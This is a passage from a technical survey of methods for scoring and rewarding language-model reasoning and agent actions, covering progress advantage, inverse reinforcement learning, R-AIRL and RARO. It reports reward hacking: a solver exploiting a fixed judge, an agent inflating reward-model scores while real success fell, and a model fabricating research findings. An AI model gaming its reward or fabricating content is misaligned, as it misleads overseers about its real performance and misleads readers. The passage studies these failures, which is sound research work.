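Advantages are harder to measure for agents. Rollouts from the middle of a task require returning to that point, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The environment also adds luck. If a sensible search happens to return nothing useful, the chance of success falls, and a before-and-after difference would penalize the search. The proper advantage of an action instead averages over the replies the environment might give.

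Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, estimate it without rollouts. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference model, typically its earlier version. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives action a in state s the probability

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and A is the advantage, calculated with the penalty included. Taking logarithms gives

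A(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

Anyone with both models can compute this ratio, which Oh and colleagues call the progress advantage. They show that it remains exact in a random environment, but that an earlier formula for recovering the reward itself does not, because the values of successive states no longer cancel.

With this method, a rare action can score well if training has made it more likely. *SAPD* also compares two models' probabilities and can also score rare actions well. In an airline-booking example, the trained model's own probabilities gave correct tool calls low scores, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary language, but the ratio of the two models' probabilities gave them positive scores.

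Oh and colleagues used the score to pick one of eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks. With Gemma4-4B, the picks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, compared with 33.1% for a random pick and 33.6% for the best competing method. With Qwen3.5-9B, the picks succeeded 62.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for a random pick and 55.8% for the best competing method. On AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks, both models did better by making one attempt without random sampling.

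These averages are somewhat inflated because the rule for combining scores was chosen separately for each task, though a single rule for all tasks still beat the other methods. One rule that worked well for picking attempts averages the scores within each step and then takes the lowest step average. Unlike a sum, this rule doesn't let high-scoring steps offset a low one, so one action that training had made less likely can give an otherwise successful attempt a low score.

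The formula also assumes that training reached its ideal end point and that the reference model is the right one, which outsiders can rarely check. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Oh and colleagues knew the true reference because they trained the model themselves. When they used that reference, choosing by score found a successful attempt among 128 on all 64 puzzles. When they used a related base model instead, choosing by score beat random picking by only 4.1 percentage points.

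## What can rollouts be scored against where no answer can be checked?

Every rollout label described so far depends on a known final answer. Suppose the quartic problem asked instead for a clear explanation of why p(0) + p(4) is the same whatever the fourth root is. A completer could still write eight endings from any step, but no program could count the good ones. Poems and grant proposals raise the same difficulty. Learned verifiers can enrich the target that rollouts are scored against, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that they don't change the target's source.

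Often the only evidence of what counts as a good answer is a collection of expert demonstrations. Scoring each rollout's ending by its resemblance to the expert's would penalize unconventional but correct endings, just as similarity labels penalize unconventional but correct steps. The other options are to have a language model judge the endings or to learn a test from the demonstrations.

A fixed judge is simpler, but a solver can learn to exploit it. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a solver to write abstracts of research papers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Haiku had to pick the real abstract from a pair in which the other was generated, and its prompt stated that the real ones were biomedical. The solver's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific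 oysters. When Bou and colleagues instead kept retraining a judge alongside the solver, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as at the start.

### Inferring a reward from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour instead of a given reward, and looks for a reward that would explain it, meaning one under which the expert does better than any other solver. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, writes this as a game between a reward r and a solver π:

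min over π, max over r, of E_expert[r] − E_π[r].

One side adjusts the reward function to widen the gap between the expert's average reward and the solver's, while the other adjusts the solver to close it.

In the adversarial form, the reward comes from a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a sample came from the expert rather than the solver. The best-known version is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, GAIL trains the discriminator to distinguish expert samples from solver samples, and uses reinforcement learning to train the solver to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

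A short calculation shows how the expert's path can creep back in. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and solver samples, and one kind of sample makes up a share e of the expert's and a share s of the solver's. The best possible estimate for that kind is

D = e/(e + s).

If experts factorise in 80% of their solutions and the solver does so in 60%, factorisations score 80/(80 + 60) = 0.57. If experts use finite differences in 1% and the solver in 5%, finite differences score 1/(1 + 5) = 0.17. Both methods are sound, but the solver loses reward for finite differences because it uses them more often than the experts do. If those two shares were swapped, finite differences would score 0.83. In the ideal case, training settles when the solver uses each method as often as the experts do and every score is 0.5, so the solver ends up using finite differences as rarely as they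 do.

The result changes if the discriminator sees only the final answer. If experts always answer 24 and the solver answers 24 half the time, an answer of 24 scores 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and any other answer scores 0, regardless of the method used to reach it.

### Outcomes or demonstrations in a text game

Choudhury compares a method that uses outcomes with one that uses demonstrations in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent types commands like "go to shelf 1" and can take at most 30 actions.

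The first method, AgentPRM, scores rollouts against a true test of success. The agent plays each task several times, and a program groups the attempts that took the same action after the same history. The label for that action is the group's average outcome, discounted for delay. A process reward model learns to predict these labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to choose actions that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the previous version of the agent. The cycle repeats with the new agent.

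InversePRM has no access to outcomes. It starts from 10,000 demonstrations by a stronger agent and, like AgentPRM, learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. But it derives the values from the identity

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current agent would take there, and γ is the discount. The reward for one step is the value before it minus the value that remains after it. With no discount, if three steps worth 1 each lie ahead, Q runs 3, 2, 1, 0 and each difference is 1. InversePRM trains a classifier on these differences, pushing them up for the expert's steps and down for steps from all the agent's earlier attempts. (The printed loss has a plus sign where this requires a minus.) Reinforcement learning on Q then works as in AgentPRM.

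An action the expert didn't take can therefore earn a high Q, as long as it leads back to states where the agent behaves like the expert. A route that differs from the expert's all the way to the goal may earn a low Q even though it succeeds. AgentPRM would give that route full credit, apart from the discount.

Both methods started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar test games each agent won.

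| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM | 64.9 | 73.9 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| InversePRM | 64.9 | 82.8 | 86.6 | not run |

The expert won 91.0%, and a model that only imitated its demonstrations won 63.4%. Choudhury says imitation is weak because the agent has trouble recovering once it leaves the expert's path. InversePRM also lets the agent act and learn from its own deviations.

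The percentages fit a test of 134 games, so InversePRM led by 12 games after the first round and by only one after the second. It is unclear how much data it saved. InversePRM used 10,000 demonstrations and about as many attempts of its own. For AgentPRM, the paper gives 10,000 attempts per round in one place and 70,000 in another, with identical success rates. InversePRM used far less data if the larger figure is right, but no less in the first round if the smaller one is, even though it had the benefit of an expert.

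Two further experiments suggest that the early lead didn't depend on rewarding resemblance to the expert. When Choudhury kept AgentPRM's reward but took half the training states from the expert's attempts, first-round success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. Without any expert states, a prompt telling the agent to form a strategy and explore possible ones raised the peak to 84%. The expert seems to have helped mainly by getting the agent into promising situations, which a trainer can do without penalising routes that differ from the expert's.

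AgentPRM scored its rollouts against true outcomes, but training still led to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without doing the task better. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the reward model's scores on validation data kept rising. The agent was optimising the reward model's predictions of success, which became unreliable as the agent's behaviour changed. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree, but all their scores rose together. The problem was visible only in the game's own success check, so in a task without one, the same training run would have looked like steady improvement.

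### Reading the working or only the answer

For reasoning problems, a critic (also called a discriminator) can read the whole solution or only the end. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method whose critic reads the whole solution and scores every word, every fifteenth word, or only the last.

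The critic's good examples are expert traces and solver traces that reach the expert's final answer. Its bad examples are solver traces that reach a different answer and expert traces that a program or language model has corrupted, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. Labelling every expert trace good and every solver trace bad would have taught the critic to recognise style. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, comparing solvers' answers with the expert's raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the corrupted traces raised the correlation to 0.54.

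This makes R-AIRL more tolerant than a plain discriminator. If a solver uses finite differences and gets 24, R-AIRL adds its trace to the good examples. It also adds a trace that merely asserts the fourth root. But comparing answers is nearly the same check that ordinary rollout labels use. Where that check works, one could sample rollouts and count those that match the expert's answer, without a learned critic.

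*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that shows a critic the question and two final answers, one from an expert and one from the solver, in random order and without the working. The critic reasons about the answers, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both solver and critic.

The best strategies for the critic and the solver depend on the rewards for a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should choose only when it is more than 55% likely to be right. The solver earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Always tying therefore earns the solver more than giving wrong answers that fool the critic half the time, but less than giving wrong answers that fool it 70% of the time.

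Because the critic does not receive the reasoning, two routes to the same answer have the same expected reward. On the quartic, the factorisation, the fourth difference and the asserted root all lead to 24 and would all normally tie with the expert. As with a known-answer reward, the solver can take any route to the answer, including a badly reasoned one. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* requires a visible step like the expert's at every stage, whereas RARO requires only an answer that can pass for the expert's.

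The table compares accuracy under three kinds of training. The solver is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, except on Countdown, where it has 1.5 billion. The R-AIRL figures are for the critic that scores only the last word.

| Method | Test | Imitation | Learned critic | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | GSM8K | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL | MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
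| R-AIRL | MedReason (medical exam questions) | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| RARO | Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | DeepMath (varied mathematics) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The two methods' rows are not directly comparable, because R-AIRL's imitation baseline copied full reasoning traces and RARO's copied only answers. In these rows, both critics beat imitation but did worse than scoring against known answers. Across three models and three datasets, R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of nine cases and did worse than scoring against known answers in all nine, even with the best placement of scores chosen for each case.

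R-AIRL was less stable when its critic scored solutions in finer detail. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 38.4% when the critic scored every word. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to noise from the critic's mistakes about individual words. The finer scores did help to locate errors. When a program changed one operator or number in a correct solution, the scores fell most sharply within seven words or symbols of the change in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. But these changes resemble the corruptions used in training, so the test doesn't show how the critic would score a sound step that no expert had taken.

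RARO's stability depended on retraining the critic on stored past answers. Without that store, the critic lost its ability to detect the solver's earlier tricks, and the solver learned to cycle through them. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and it ended up declaring ties by default. Accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest solver was 35.4% without the store, compared with 41.3% for the full method.

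Poetry is closer to the intended use, because no program can check a poem. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest RARO model's poems were rated better than the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for imitation. The rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and colleagues leave open how much of the oscillation reflected real differences in taste.

### When the answer is the path

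Hiding the reasoning protects unusual methods only if the final answer doesn't reveal them. In a proof problem, the answer is the proof, so a critic that compares a proof by finite differences with an expert's proof by factorisation sees the difference in method that RARO otherwise conceals. The critic may call a tie if it can follow both proofs, but it may also have learned that experts factorise and use that to pick out the expert's proof.

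In recent work, Bou and colleagues reward a solver using a judge that is given one answer at a time, without the reasoning. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set. In a programming version of Countdown, the solver reached 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge, compared with 85.8% when trained on a true check, though the judge-trained solver trained for longer. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 71.8%. Even late in training, the judge still distinguished the solver's answers from the references better than chance. Bou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the puzzles have several correct answers. If so, the judge was giving some correct expressions lower scores because they were unlike the reference.

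*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains its discriminator using only solver outputs that a verifier has passed, so that it doesn't just learn to tell human answers from obvious mistakes. Instead, it learns how correct human answers differ from correct machine answers. This is useful for teaching a style, but it would work against a valid method that people seldom use.

Scoring by resemblance can also reward fabrication. For their hardest test, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of US medical research grants from the title alone. Biomedical experts shown a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 37% when the generated abstract came from one of three leading commercial models. The trained model's later abstracts argued from preliminary findings to hypotheses, as real ones do, but it had only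 the title to work from, so it must have made the findings up.

The good results on mathematics and puzzles also call for caution because all three teams used correct answers to decide which version of the solver to keep or report, even though they kept those answers out of the training reward. Someone training a model to write poems or proposals would have no such check, and a run that continues too long can get worse, as AgentPRM's did when it fell from 82% to 70%.

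### Scoring the endings with a learned critic

The two ideas can be combined. From each prefix, a completer writes N endings, a learned critic scores each one between 0 and 1, and the step label is the average:

label = (D(ending 1) + … + D(ending N))/N.

An unusual step would then earn credit whenever it led to an ending the critic accepted, even if the expert had never written that step.

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested this arrangement on an earlier generation of text models, with single words or characters as the steps. The model that generated the text also wrote the rollouts, and a discriminator trained on real and generated text scored the endings. Another version used the same rollouts but scored the endings by BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with reference texts. The discriminator version did slightly better on artificial data from a known source.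 Its mismatch with the source was 8.74, compared with 8.95 for the BLEU version and 9.04 for plain imitation.

In a second experiment, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by humans. They said yes for 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of those from a model trained by imitation and 60% of the real ones. SeqGAN's training was unstable if the generator improved for too long before the discriminator caught up. These results don't show that the method spares unusual reasoning, because poems have no correct answer and the goal was to match existing text. None of the recent methods for reasoning and agents described here scores a step by applying a discriminator to rollouts from it. RARO and the judge used by Bou and colleagues score only finished answers, R-AIRL's critic scores the reasoning directly, and InversePRM learns step values from the expert's transitions.

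The combined label would still be too low for sound steps that the completer can't use and too high for errors that it repairs, and the critic's own mistakes would come on top. Suppose it accepts a bad ending with probability α and rejects a good one with probability β. If V is the completer's true chance of a good ending, the average label is

V(1 − β) + (1 − V)α = α + (1 − α − β)V.

If the critic passes 20% of bad endings (α = 0.2) and rejects 10% of good ones (β = 0.1), steps with values of 0.25 and 0.75 get labels of about 0.38 and 0.73. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.35, and extra rollouts can't restore it. The hard estimate, which accepts a step if any rollout passes, would be affected much more. With eight rollouts, it would accept a step that led only to bad endings 83% of the time, if the critic's mistakes are independent.

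The order of the labels can change if the critic is stricter with unfamiliar endings. Let β be 0.5 for endings that use finite differences and 0.1 for the rest. A finite-difference step with a value of 0.75 then gets a label of 0.43, the same as an ordinary step with a value of 0.32. The completer could also raise the label by dropping the unusual idea and finishing as an expert would. Testing the ending would then reintroduce the preference for the expert's path, even though no one had compared the step with a reference. A critic that sees only a short final answer avoids this bias.

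Keeping the critic up to date would also cause problems. In the earlier example, the score for answering 24 falls from 0.67 when the solver is right half the time to 0.5 when it is always right. Labels from different stages of training are therefore on different scales, and a process reward model trained on a mixture of them would learn partly from differences in when the labels were made. If a separate completer writes the endings, they may also differ from both the expert's work and the solver's, the only two kinds the critic was trained to distinguish.

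Restricting what the critic can reward may help spare unconventional reasoning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits its discriminator to named properties of a response, so that people can inspect the resulting reward. For a proof, these properties could include valid algebra and a complete argument but not the choice of method. Someone would still have to judge whether each line of algebra was valid, which rollouts were meant to make unnecessary.

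Computation is another obstacle. *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (2018) notes that scoring many rollouts from each point is precise but very computationally intensive. It instead trains the discriminator to score unfinished text directly, which adds almost no computation. But a critic that scores unfinished work goes back to judging the path itself, so an unfamiliar step could lose credit before any rollout has shown where it leads.
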